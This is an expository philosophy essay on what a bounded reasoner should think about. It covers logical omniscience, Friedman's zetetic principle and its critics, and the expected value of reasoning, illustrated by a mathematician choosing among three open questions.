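# Norms of inquiry for logical questions: what a reasoner with limited time should think about

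## Logical questions and reasoners who cannot answer them all

Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to everything that follows from them, but nobody has time to work out all the consequences. Norms of inquiry for logical questions are proposals about what a reasoner with limited time, memory and computing power (a bounded agent) ought to think about, and when it ought to stop. A logical question is one that reasoning alone can settle, because logic, mathematics or a known computation fixes its answer. Philosophers mostly come to the subject from the theory of rational belief, and computer scientists from the design of programs that have to act before a deadline.

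Suppose a mathematician has one free hour and three open questions: whether the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi is odd, whether a lemma she needs for a longer proof holds, and whether a program she has written will ever halt on a given input. Her computer can work out the digit in fifty minutes, so she is certain to get that answer if she spends the hour on it, but it may be of no use to her. The lemma might take ten minutes or ten years to settle, and if it is false, an hour spent looking for a proof may be wasted. The program is harder still. Running it for long enough will show that it halts if it does, but will never settle the question if it doesn't, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method decides all such cases. She cannot do all three, so she has to decide how to spend the hour.

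### Logical and empirical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what is special about logical questions with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker knows which algorithm the computer runs but not what it will output. One possible reason is that the input is determined by a coin toss the onlooker missed. This uncertainty is empirical, and thinking alone cannot remove it because somebody has to look at the coin. Another possible reason is that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the onlooker has not worked it out. This uncertainty is logical, so thinking can and should change the onlooker's mind without any new observation of the outside world.

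A sensible onlooker might be equally unsure in both cases and bet at even odds, but the remedies differ. Most practical uncertainty mixes the two kinds. An engineer may be unsure both how much traffic a bridge will carry and what the equations imply about a given load. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the extreme case, in which an agent is certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe but unsure of most of what that description implies.

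The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, was long the standard example of a claim with plenty of evidence and no proof, and Garrabrant and colleagues used it that way in 2016. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines long, in the proof-checking language Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the formal statement and the proof are correct. The proof settled the question without any experiment, by deriving the answer from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted. Reasoning alone can therefore settle a logical question, but it isn't necessarily the easiest way to do so, and most people who are now certain of the result rely on testimony.

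### Why the probability axioms leave nothing to find out

The usual way to represent uncertainty is with credences, which are degrees of belief given as numbers from 0 to 1. On the standard view, called probabilism, a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives these in three clauses: a logical truth gets credence 1, a logical falsehood gets credence 0, and for any two sentences A and B, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

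These look harmless, and yet anyone who obeys them and is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. The argument takes two lines:

1. If A entails B, then "not-A or B" is a logical truth, so 1 = c(not-A or B) ≤ c(not-A) + c(B) = 1 − c(A) + c(B), which gives c(A) ≤ c(B).
2. Let B be any theorem and A the conjunction of the axioms used in its proof. Since c(A) = 1, it follows that c(B) = 1.

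So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, the mathematician must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has not computed any digits. This is the problem of logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces an older version of it, for all-or-nothing knowledge, to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka.

It is hard to believe that rationality demands this of anyone. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and uses one to check Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The student understands the formula but is unsure of it at first, and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Neither the initial doubt nor the growing confidence seems irrational.

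The standard theory does even worse at guiding the choice of what to think about. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. It is seconds before noon, Watson has never seen the puzzle before, and the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look. But on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so looking is irrational because it takes a little effort and gains him nothing. Likewise, the theory implies that the mathematician already has her digit, so working it out has zero value. The same holds for every question that a proof could settle, so the theory cannot rank these questions.

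Omniscience has some merit as an ideal that real reasoners approach by thinking longer, and Pettigrew keeps it as a requirement on agents with no limits of computation or storage. But no computer, however fast, could be such an agent. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities that obey the addition rule and give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. No algorithm computes such probabilities. The nearest thing is a procedure whose successive guesses converge on the right number in the limit, but at no finite stage can we tell how far off the current guess is, or even in which direction. If the probabilities must give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, then no formula of arithmetic can even define them.

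### Hacking's personally possible worlds

The best-known argument for the axioms is the Dutch book argument. Someone whose credences break the axioms will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world, and accepting a certain loss is irrational. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. If only the logically possible worlds count, the argument requires logical omniscience. But someone who has not worked out all the logic may not recognize that a set of bets loses in every one of those worlds.

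Hacking's remedy was to use personally possible worlds. Each one assigns truth values to sentences in a way the agent has not yet ruled out, even if the assignment is logically impossible. For example, a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes is personally possible for someone who has never seen Euclid's proof. Pettigrew shows that the Dutch book argument, applied to these worlds, supports a weaker norm. An agent's credences must be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments in its personally possible worlds, so it must be certain only of sentences that are true in all of them.

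On this picture, to reason is to rule out worlds, much as seeing a goat in front of you rules out the worlds without a goat there. In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the disjunction "A or B", but the agent has not yet attended to its form.

| What the agent has worked out | Worlds still open | What its credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | No constraint |
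| C is "A or B" | 4 | c(A) and c(B) are each at most c(C), and c(C) is at most c(A) + c(B) |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | c(C) = c(A) + c(B) |

At the start, the agent may even be less confident of C than of A. Each discovery rules out worlds and tightens the constraints on the agent's credences. By the last row, the agent's credences in these sentences must obey the ordinary addition rule for incompatible alternatives.

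The obvious objection is that the norm is too lenient, since a person who never thinks breaks no rule. Elga and Rayo show why requiring everyone to respect obvious entailments fails to fix this. In a proof with a thousand obvious steps, if credence may not fall at any step, then c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(A₁₀₀₀), and the agent must be at least as sure of the far-from-obvious conclusion as of the premise. The requirement therefore brings back logical omniscience, or most of it. Elga and Rayo instead give one agent several credence functions, each for a different condition of choice. A crossword solver who can spell "dreamt" may still be unable to think of a word ending in MT, because what she knows is available for some purposes and not for others.

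Pettigrew answers the complaint differently. Someone who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" is open to criticism because the reasoning would have taken almost no effort. A beginner who doubts a harder law may be blameless, since deriving it would take the beginner far more effort than it would take a logic teacher. This account seems to me to avoid the trouble with chains, because effort adds up over a thousand easy steps. It also places the lazy reasoner's fault in what it failed to think about rather than in its credences, so a norm of inquiry takes over much of the role that omniscience used to play.

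### Measuring how wrong a credence is

To say what a reasoner might gain by thinking, one needs a measure of how far a credence is from the truth. A common choice is Brier inaccuracy, the squared distance between the credence and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A credence of 0.7 has inaccuracy (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the sentence is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false.

An agent that does not know whether the sentence is true cannot compute its own inaccuracy, but it can compute what it expects that inaccuracy to be, by averaging over the open possibilities with its present credences as weights. With credence p in a single sentence, the expected inaccuracy is

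p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For p = 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls toward zero as p nears 0 or 1.

An agent cannot lower its expected inaccuracy just by adopting a different credence. If its credence is p, the expected inaccuracy of switching to x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x = p. Inaccuracy measures with this feature are called strictly proper, and Pettigrew's accuracy arguments assume such a measure. The agent can therefore expect to become more accurate only by learning something.

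Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.5 that the digit is odd, 0.8 that the lemma holds and 0.3 that the program halts. Her expected inaccuracies are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.21, so if she went by these alone she would spend the hour on the digit. But they measure only how unsure she is now. They leave out the chance that an hour's work would change anything, which may be slim for the program, and the longer proof that depends on the lemma.

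### Credence now, revision, and what to work on next

Her situation raises three questions, and Pettigrew has a separate norm for each. One is what credence she should have now, given her reasoning so far. Personal possibility constrains this only loosely. Until she has ruled some worlds out, she may be 90 percent sure that a distant digit of pi is a 7, though 10 percent looks like the sensible figure. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to proposals that relax the axioms until a proof arrives, since these don't settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Their answer is the logical inductor, a sequence of credences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit.

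When an agent proves a sentence it already had a credence in, it should revise its credences by conditionalizing. It drops the worlds where that sentence is false and scales up the weights on the rest so that they again sum to 1. Pettigrew extends the rule to discoveries that the agent had no sentence for. In one of his examples, an agent has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and then learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true. With the weights he assigns to the open worlds, the new credences are 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10.

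Neither answer settles how the mathematician should use her hour. She could hold exactly the right credences in all three sentences, and know exactly how she would revise them after any proof, and still have to choose between the digit, the lemma and the program. Norms of inquiry govern this choice of what to work on next. Pettigrew uses the statistician I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to weigh the expected benefit of reasoning against the resources it takes. Elga and Rayo likewise apply the rule of maximizing expected utility to what an agent should attend to next in a train of thought. A theory of credence can be very good without addressing this choice. Garrabrant and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own algorithm that it does not "think about what to think about".

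## Friedman's conflict between norms of inquiry and norms of belief

Whichever question the mathematician picks, she will fail to learn other things that she could easily have learned in that hour. Jane Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that this conflicts with some of the least controversial norms in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief.

In her main example, Friedman imagines that she is in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour she could also learn a huge amount by watching the crowd, or draw new conclusions from what she already knows. If she does much of either, she will lose count. So she ignores nearly all of these opportunities, and it seems that she should.

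### ZIP and the two permissions

Friedman calls norms of inquiry zetetic norms, after a Greek verb for seeking. The norm at work in the counting case is her Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP):

- ZIP: If you want to figure out a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.

It conflicts with two permissions that Friedman places near the core of present-day epistemology. She uses "judging a claim" to mean forming a belief in it.

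- Evidence permission: If you have excellent evidence for a claim at some time, you may judge it at that time.
- Knowledge permission: If you are in a position to come to know a claim at some time, you may come to know it at that time.

Both are weak. Neither requires anybody to believe anything, and to deny the second is to hold that a person can gain a piece of knowledge and make an epistemic mistake by doing so. Friedman's argument against combining them with ZIP runs as follows:

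1. An inquirer wants to figure out a question very soon, and at time t she can only manage it by concentrating.
2. By ZIP, she ought to concentrate at t.
3. Her attention is limited, so she cannot both concentrate and judge some unrelated claim p at t.
4. If she ought to do one thing at t and cannot do another as well, she may not do the other. So she may not judge p at t.
5. She has excellent evidence for p and is in a position to know it. By either permission, she may judge p at t.
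6. ZIP and the permissions are all epistemic norms.
7. So epistemic norms both allow her to judge p at t and forbid it.

The deadline matters because an aim without one doesn't determine what to do at any given minute. Someone with ten years to count the windows can watch the crowd today. Friedman therefore limits the argument to urgent inquiries, which she thinks are common. For example, people need to find their keys before they can leave the house.

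Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, points out that the step from "ought" to "may not" rules out epistemic dilemmas, in which a person cannot satisfy every norm that applies to her. A philosopher who accepts such dilemmas can say that the window counter is in one, and no contradiction follows.

Friedman also gives ZIP narrow scope, meaning that the "ought" attaches only to the second half of the conditional. Anyone who wants an answer therefore ought to take the means to it. On a wide-scope reading, you ought to make the whole conditional true, which you could do by giving up the question. The window counter could then watch the crowd without violating ZIP, as long as she stopped wanting the number. Friedman doubts that this helps much. When an inquirer has excellent reason to want the answer, as someone with a job to finish does, it still seems that she ought to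 take the means.

The most disputed assumption is that ZIP is an epistemic norm. Without it, the clash would be an ordinary conflict between practical and epistemic demands. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, gives the example of someone running to save a drowning child, who should not slow down to work out that 89 is prime. This is no reason to revise epistemology, because the demand to keep running is practical. Friedman thinks ZIP is epistemic because people get from ignorance to knowledge by following it. ZIP is a norm about means and ends, but she thinks it can still be epistemic, since many epistemologists hold that people should follow their evidence precisely because it is a means to knowing more.

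The window counter breaks neither permission, since nobody has to act on a permission, but the norms still contradict each other. Some epistemologists hold the stronger view that we ought to judge whatever our evidence supports. If they are right, she will violate some norm whatever she does.

### Consequences nobody has drawn yet

One possible objection is that the window counter doesn't have the evidence. On some views of attention, a person absorbed in counting has no perceptual evidence about the people walking past. Friedman doubts those views, and she notes that her argument doesn't need perceptual evidence. Any other evidence that the inquirer could follow will do, and everyone has plenty of it, because nobody has worked out all the implications of what they know. The window counter could work out whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life, or what time it is in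 Shanghai. If she saw someone walking a dog on the way, she could infer that the person was not walking a peacock or a polar bear.

This makes deduction a central case. An inquirer can look away from the crowd, but she still has her own knowledge, and as Haziza notes, evidence for a claim is also evidence for each of its logical consequences. There are infinitely many of these, and drawing any of them takes attention. An agent with unlimited time and attention could draw them all and still finish its count. Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, makes this point about ideal inquirers generally. Friedman's conflict is therefore a problem for bounded agents, and assuming logical omniscience would hide much of it.

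The same conflict can arise in pure mathematics. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove, before a seminar at noon, a theorem about exactly which whole numbers are the sum of two squares. She has just shown that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is such a sum. It follows immediately that 101 is one, as are 109, 113 and infinitely many other primes. She could also infer that either 101 is a sum of two squares or the moon is made of cheese. Each inference takes a few seconds and gives her new knowledge. But she still has to deal with the primes that leave a remainder of 3, and she has barely enough time for that.

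ZIP forbids the mathematician to stop for the corollaries, but the knowledge permission lets her derive any of them she likes. Friedman allows that an inquirer can learn a few incidental facts without harm, and the mathematician can surely spend five seconds on 101. The contradiction arises when deriving one more corollary would keep her from finding the proof.

It matters that the corollaries are easy, because the axioms she accepts also entail the unproved part of the theorem, if it is provable, and yet it would be absurd to tell her that she may believe it. Friedman mentions in a note that the evidence permission officially needs a clause about basing a belief on the evidence. In mathematics, basing a belief on the axioms usually means working through a derivation. So a permission to judge a theorem on that basis is in effect a permission to spend time deriving it, when ZIP requires her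 to spend that time elsewhere.

### Friedman's case for changing epistemology

Friedman considers several responses to the conflict. We could accept contradictory norms, move ZIP out of epistemology, reject it altogether, or reject the two permissions. She thinks each option has real drawbacks but leans toward rejecting the permissions. People would still often be permitted to believe what their evidence supports, but roughly only when doing so serves their inquiries in the right way.

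Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but instead you eavesdrop and learn that someone at the next table had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. On Friedman's view, you were not permitted to form this belief, even though you now know it. She acknowledges that she must therefore reject at least one of two natural claims: that people are justified in believing whatever they know, and that forming a justified belief is permissible. The same holds for the mathematician who fails to finish her theorem but comes away knowing that 101, 109 and 113 are sums of two squares.

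The companion paper *Zetetic Epistemology* (Friedman 2020) defends this result more fully. It follows an inquiry from the moment someone becomes curious, through the active search, until the question is settled. Traditional epistemic norms mostly concern the end of this process. They cover whether the evidence was good enough and whether the resulting belief is knowledge, but not whether the question was worth asking or the method was good. Friedman finds it hard to justify stopping there. She cites the astronomer John Herschel, who wrote in 1831 that passive observation and active experiment differ in degree rather than in kind. It is odd for epistemologists to assess what people do with information that happens to come their way but ignore what they do to get the information they need.

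The same point applies to reasoning. A mathematician may notice that a lemma follows from something she proved last week, or she may spend a month looking for a proof. It would be strange if epistemology covered the first case but not the second.

Friedman admits in the same paper that adding norms for the whole of inquiry makes epistemology inconsistent unless something else is dropped, and that some of the new verdicts are hard to accept. She advises investigating further before giving up. She also asks her opponents why anyone should conform to the traditional norms if they are not norms for figuring things out. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, compares this with asking why anyone should conform to moral norms, and suggests that epistemologists may not owe an answer. Moral norms apply to people whether or not they serve anyone's goals, and epistemic norms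 may too.

### Wanting an answer and having reason to seek it

Several critics object that ZIP turns a mere want into an obligation. Steglich-Petersen imagines someone who wants, for no good reason, to know how many blades of grass are on a lawn. This hardly obliges them to start counting. Flamini gives a more sinister case, in which someone wants to know how to kill a business partner and hide the body.

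Steglich-Petersen therefore replaces ZIP with a principle about reasons. If there is a reason to figure out a question, then there is a reason to take any action that has a positive probability of helping. The strength of the reason to act depends on the strength of the reason to figure out the question and on how likely the action is to help.

This improves on ZIP for mathematics, where few means are strictly necessary. A theorem may have a dozen proofs, so a mathematician who tries induction first isn't taking a necessary means to proving it. But the change does not remove Friedman's conflict, as Steglich-Petersen and Flamini both accept. When there is decisive reason to settle a question and only one way to do it, the inquirer ought to take that way, but the permissions still allow her to do something else.

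To remove the conflict, Steglich-Petersen denies that evidence alone gives someone a reason to believe something. On this account, the aim of an inquiry is to believe the true answer. Counting windows helps the inquirer achieve that aim, and she achieves it when she believes the right number. So a reason to settle the question is also a reason to count the windows and to believe the right number, and epistemic reasons are just reasons that carry over to beliefs in this way. Evidence still matters because it affects how likely a belief is to be the true answer, but there must also be some reason to want the answer. Flamini explains that the inquirer outside Grand Central is now weighing reasons of a single kind, and her reason to find out how many windows there are is stronger than her reason to find out about the passers-by. Likewise, the mathematician has at most a weak reason to believe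 that 109 is a sum of two squares, and a strong one to get on with her theorem.

Flamini objects that the principle yields too many reasons. Suppose you have promised a friend with diabetes to find out how much sugar would be fatal. A lethal experiment on other patients would probably tell you, so the principle gives you a reason to conduct it. Flamini thinks you have no such reason, not even an outweighed one. Flamini's own principle is only that anyone with a final reason to figure something out, meaning one that does not derive from some further aim, has a reason to take some means to it. This principle does not specify which means or cover beliefs, so Steglich-Petersen's unification no longer follows.

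Falbo raises what looks like a more serious problem for any account that grounds all epistemic norms in inquiry. Giada is reading under a tree, looks up, and comes to believe that a bird just flew by. She was not wondering about birds and may never have any use for the belief, but it is still rational, and the natural explanation is that it fits her evidence. Similarly, someone who happens to notice that 113 is 64 plus 49 is rational to believe that it is a sum of two squares, even with no reason to care. A defender can say that everyone always has some reason to want true beliefs, but this still seems to make the rationality of a belief depend on the evidence, only indirectly.

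### What the permissions are about

Haziza keeps ZIP and grants that it is epistemic, but argues that philosophers have misstated the evidence permission. It should apply only when someone takes up a claim. If you have excellent evidence for p and you take some attitude to p, you may judge p, but whether to take up p is a separate question.

There are independent reasons for the change. Someone who ought to judge everything that her evidence supports would have to form countless beliefs at once, including every trivial "or" statement that follows from what she knows. Haziza's version does not require this. It also suits deduction particularly well, because taking up a corollary and working on it is the part of deriving it that takes time and effort. If the mathematician never considers whether 109 is a sum of two squares, the conditional permission gives her no permission that ZIP takes away.

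A difficulty remains if she has begun to think about 109 but could still stop. If the condition is now met, and she may therefore judge the corollary, the original contradiction seems to return. Haziza deals with this for the stronger norm, which says "ought", by giving it wide scope, so that the reasoner can comply by ceasing to think about 109. The permission would have to stay conditional in a similar way.

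Haziza's other argument separates forming a belief from having it. A student who breaks an exam rule by taking a photograph with a phone may still be permitted to keep the picture. Likewise, a person who should have been working on something else may have been wrong to form a belief but right to hold it. Nobody would tell the mathematician, once the seminar is over, to stop believing that 101 is a sum of two squares because she worked it out at the wrong moment.

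The reply in Thorstad, *Inquiry and the epistemic*, rests entirely on a distinction of this kind. Thorstad's "focal point view" assesses beliefs separately from the inquiries behind them. The clearest illustration is a practical one. A lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and goes straight in after the nearest, though she could have seen that another was in more danger. She formed the wrong intention, but she reached it by the right procedure, because a longer look would have taken too much time. We need both verdicts to describe what happened, and they don't contradict each other.

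Thorstad reads the traditional norms as norms for beliefs alone, so the evidence permission allows someone to have a belief but does not allow her to go and form it. Leading defenders of such norms have said as much. Richard Feldman, for example, explicitly said that the view that beliefs should fit the evidence does not address how to conduct inquiry over time. Friedman had considered norms for states of belief and found it uncomfortable that someone might be allowed to have a belief that she was not allowed to acquire, but Haziza's photograph makes that combination look rather ordinary.

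Falbo objects that a norm of inquiry can apply to having a belief as well as to forming it. Enzo, a scientist, works well only when he thinks that his colleagues like him. They plainly don't, but he convinces himself by wishful thinking that they do, and his research flourishes. If the belief is a means to his scientific aims, a norm like ZIP seems to favour his having it, while the evidence counts against that same belief. A mathematical counterpart is someone who will keep looking for a proof only if she feels far surer of the theorem than her evidence warrants. Thorstad, discussing a similar case, says that such a person may inquire rationally and believe irrationally. That is plausible, but it requires that norms of inquiry never count as reasons to hold a belief, and Falbo thinks they may.

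Thorstad also connects the debate with an older one about limited agents. In 1976 the economist Herbert Simon described a turn from substantive to procedural rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one given the person's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational if it comes from a suitable process of deliberation. If a chess player with a minute left uses a sensible method but picks the second-best move, the choice is procedurally but not substantively rational. Thorstad says that Friedman makes Simon's turn in epistemology by identifying epistemic norms with norms of inquiry, though this is not the only way to make it.

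The focal point view keeps the account of rational belief and adds an account of rational procedure. Thorstad has since developed a theory of rational inquiry along these lines. This approach seems better for logical questions, because a person can end up with suitable credences and still have spent her time badly.

### Epistemic or practical?

The remaining critics deny that ZIP is an epistemic norm. Falbo compares inquiry with cooking. Charlie wants to make a gourmet dinner, so he has a reason to go to the grocery store, but it would be silly to posit a special domain of gastronomic norms to explain that reason. He is taking the means to his end, which is a matter of practical rationality. Likewise, the norm for counting windows isn't epistemic just because the counting is done to gain knowledge. Falbo adds the philosopher Horowitz's worry that too many norms would otherwise count as epistemic.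 People inquire better when they aren't hungry, but surely no epistemic norm requires them to eat a sandwich.

Falbo discusses a reply from Christoph Kelp, who also builds epistemology on inquiry. Kelp argues that trying to find something out is part of inquiring, much as aiming for checkmate is part of playing chess, whereas a person can go to the grocery store without wanting to cook. For Kelp, this built-in aim gives inquiry norms of its own. Falbo answers that archery and Pokémon cards have built-in aims too, and that it would be extravagant to give each of them a separate domain of norms.

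Flamini reaches a similar conclusion by asking what could oblige someone to inquire. Not knowing the recipe for carbonara is epistemically worse than knowing it, but this obliges nobody to look it up. A new chef at a restaurant that specialises in carbonara does have a duty to find out, because the job requires it. A surgeon who is certain which kidney to remove has no epistemic reason to check again, yet professional ethics requires it. Flamini infers that duties to inquire are always practical. Friedman's conflict is then between a practical duty and an epistemic permission, much like the one between saving the child and working out that 89 is prime.

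Friedman anticipated this response and thinks that anyone who gives it still concedes a good deal. If ZIP is practical, then practical norms regularly forbid what epistemic norms allow, and so strongly affect what people may believe and when. That is true, but it seems less of a problem for mathematics than she suggests, because the practical norm limits which theorems a person works on and doesn't affect whether a proof is acceptable.

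Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, argues that calling ZIP epistemic has even worse consequences than Friedman admits. Erika, out for an idle walk, checks a reliable website and learns that her local cinema is showing her favourite film at eight. Eric, an estate agent, forms the same belief from the same website, but five minutes before clients arrive, when he should be checking the property for problems. If ZIP is epistemic, her judgment was epistemically permissible and his was not, although they had the same evidence. Friedman could answer that they differ epistemically because they have different questions on their research agendas. Domínguez replies that practical concerns ultimately determine which questions come first, so whether a judgment is epistemically permissible would vary with the person's schedule.

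In another of Domínguez's cases, Marcus is sitting on a bench when he ought to be at home doing a school assignment, and he sees a man run into number 12. When the police ask where the pickpocket went, Marcus tells them, and they are right to believe him. It would be odd if they were epistemically permitted to learn this from him but he had not been permitted to learn it himself. The same could be true of the mathematician. If a colleague needs to know whether 109 is a sum of two squares, her derivation is as good as anyone's, even if she ought to have been doing something else when she found it.

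These cases are a strong argument against the premise that ZIP is epistemic, at least if "epistemic" keeps the meaning it has when we assess a proof. But they don't weaken ZIP as a practical norm. Falbo, Flamini, Domínguez and Friedman can all agree that the mathematician with a good reason to finish her theorem should go back to it. They disagree about whether epistemology has to change its norms of belief, which doesn't affect what a bounded agent should think about in the next hour.

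### Where the question comes from

ZIP has a further problem as a guide to how the window counter should spend that hour. Suppose that while she is counting, a bystander tells a friend that the symptoms of a stroke include a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. If she took this in, she would lose count, have to start again and miss her deadline, so ZIP implies that she ought not to listen. But it is hard to believe that she ought to keep counting when the number of windows is worth some money to her and knowing the symptoms might one day let her save a life.

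Friedman qualifies ZIP in two ways that bear on such a case. First, ZIP covers only what a person ought to do as an inquirer, so the window counter should perhaps leave if someone from the window factory calls about a welding accident. The stroke case is different because what competes with the count is itself something to learn. Second, ZIP as stated ignores competing questions, and Friedman suggests adding a rider such as "other things being equal". But until she overheard the conversation, the window counter had no question about strokes that she wanted to answer, so ZIP had none to apply to. Even if she had, the rider would only mean that ZIP no longer settles what she should do.

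The mathematician with one hour and three questions is even worse off, because ZIP requires her to work on the digit, the lemma and the program, and she doesn't have time for all three. ZIP is also little help once she has chosen a question. Until she has proved the lemma, she doesn't know which steps the proof needs, and if the program never halts, there may be no way to find that out. Friedman says that a full set of norms for inquiry would cover when to switch questions and when to give up, but ZIP doesn't cover either.

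All of this follows because the principle starts from a question that someone already wants to answer. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman describes the earlier step, choosing which questions to pursue, as a bottleneck. People are curious about far more than they can actively investigate, so they can pursue only a few questions at a time. Friedman lists considerations that might bear on the choice, including how curious the person is, how much they need the answer, what it would be worth, how likely they are to get it and how hard the work would be. She does not say how to weigh these considerations, and in the mathematician's case they favor different questions. The mathematician is certain to get the digit within the hour, but her longer proof needs the lemma.

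## The expected value of reasoning

The mathematician needs a way to weigh the considerations that Friedman lists. Decision theorists have one for observations. They take the difference between how well an agent expects to choose with a piece of information and without it, then subtract the value of what the agent gives up to get it. The same calculation works for proofs if we allow that an agent can be unsure about logic.

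### The value of information theorem

It seems obvious that we should base decisions on more evidence rather than less, but less obvious why. In 1931 the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson gave the example of a playing card drawn from an ordinary pack and lying face down on a table. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But a closer look shows a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so why should someone betting on the card prefer 1/5?

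Hosiasson answered that a bettor with more information expects to gain at least as much from her choices, and often more. Frank Ramsey had worked out a version of this in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea forward to Leonard Savage, who proved it independently in 1954, and to I. J. Good, whose three-page note of 1967 introduced it to most philosophers. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also credits David Blackwell, who extended the result in 1951.

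Suppose an agent will have to choose one of several acts. Write c(w) for her credence in the world w, and u(a, w) for how good act a would be for her in that world. She will take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of c(w) × u(a, w) over all the worlds. Before choosing, she can find out which of the propositions E₁, …, Eₖ is true, where exactly one of them is true in each world. Let V(a, Eᵢ) be the part of a's expected utility that comes from the worlds where Eᵢ is true. Then the theorem is:

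maxₐ [V(a, E₁) + … + V(a, Eₖ)] ≤ maxₐ V(a, E₁) + … + maxₐ V(a, Eₖ)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing now, and the right side is the expected utility of finding out first. The proof is short:

1. If she learns Eᵢ and conditionalizes, only the worlds where it is true still count, in the same proportions as before, so she will pick whichever act maximizes V(a, Eᵢ). Seen from now, that possibility contributes maxₐ V(a, Eᵢ) to her expected utility.
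2. Let b be the act she would choose without finding out. For each i, V(b, Eᵢ) is at most maxₐ V(a, Eᵢ), because b is one of the acts she could still pick.
3. Adding these up over all the Eᵢ gives the theorem.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of adding and maximizing. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the possibilities, while someone who finds out first can pick a different act for each. The gain is positive if she gives some credence to learning something that would make another act better than the one she would choose now.

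Suppose the mathematician must decide tomorrow whether to build her longer proof on the lemma or to take a detour that avoids it. Building on the lemma is worth 10 units if it holds and −10 if it doesn't. The detour is worth 5 either way. With credence 0.8 in the lemma, she expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from building on it, which is more than 5, so she will build on it. If she could settle the lemma first, she would build on it if it held and take the detour if it didn't, and she would expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Settling the lemma is therefore worth 9 − 6 = 3 units.

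The theorem is not trivial, because true information can do harm, as Pettigrew shows with an example about the weather. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units, and going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10. She goes out, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 units instead of 8, even though she responded correctly to true information. But before she knew what she would learn, finding out whether it was raining had a higher expected value than choosing straight away, at ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8 ≈ 9.3 against 8.

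The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Whatever the agent learns is true, and the propositions she might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each world.
- She will update by conditionalization and then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and she is certain of this in advance.
- Learning is free.
- Learning does not alter the decision problem. The same acts are still available afterwards, and finding out doesn't change how well they would work. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms mentions, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.

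Each condition can fail, for reasoning as well as for observation. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem itself may be false, and that gathering free information is rational only when it is a way of making your act depend on the answer to a question.

### From observations to proofs

To apply the theorem to logic, we let the worlds in the formula be Hacking's personally possible worlds. A piece of reasoning is then a way of finding out which Eᵢ is true. The proof still works because none of its steps requires the worlds to be logically possible. Hacking noticed in 1967 that agents could use the theorem to decide when to do logic, and Pettigrew has since worked out the details.

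Pettigrew proves a practical version and an accuracy version. The practical version is the inequality above, applied to personally possible worlds. Reasoning always costs a limited agent some time and effort, so the useful form of it includes a cost. If a piece of reasoning costs r units of utility, the agent is obliged to do it whenever

r < (expected utility of reasoning first) − (expected utility of choosing now).

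So the mathematician should settle the lemma if that would take less than 3 units, and build on it without checking if it would take more.

The accuracy version, which Graham Oddie proved for empirical evidence in 1997, applies even when the agent has no decision to make. If she will conditionalize on what she learns, then under any strictly proper measure of inaccuracy she never expects learning to make her less accurate. She expects it to make her more accurate if there is some chance that it will change her credences.

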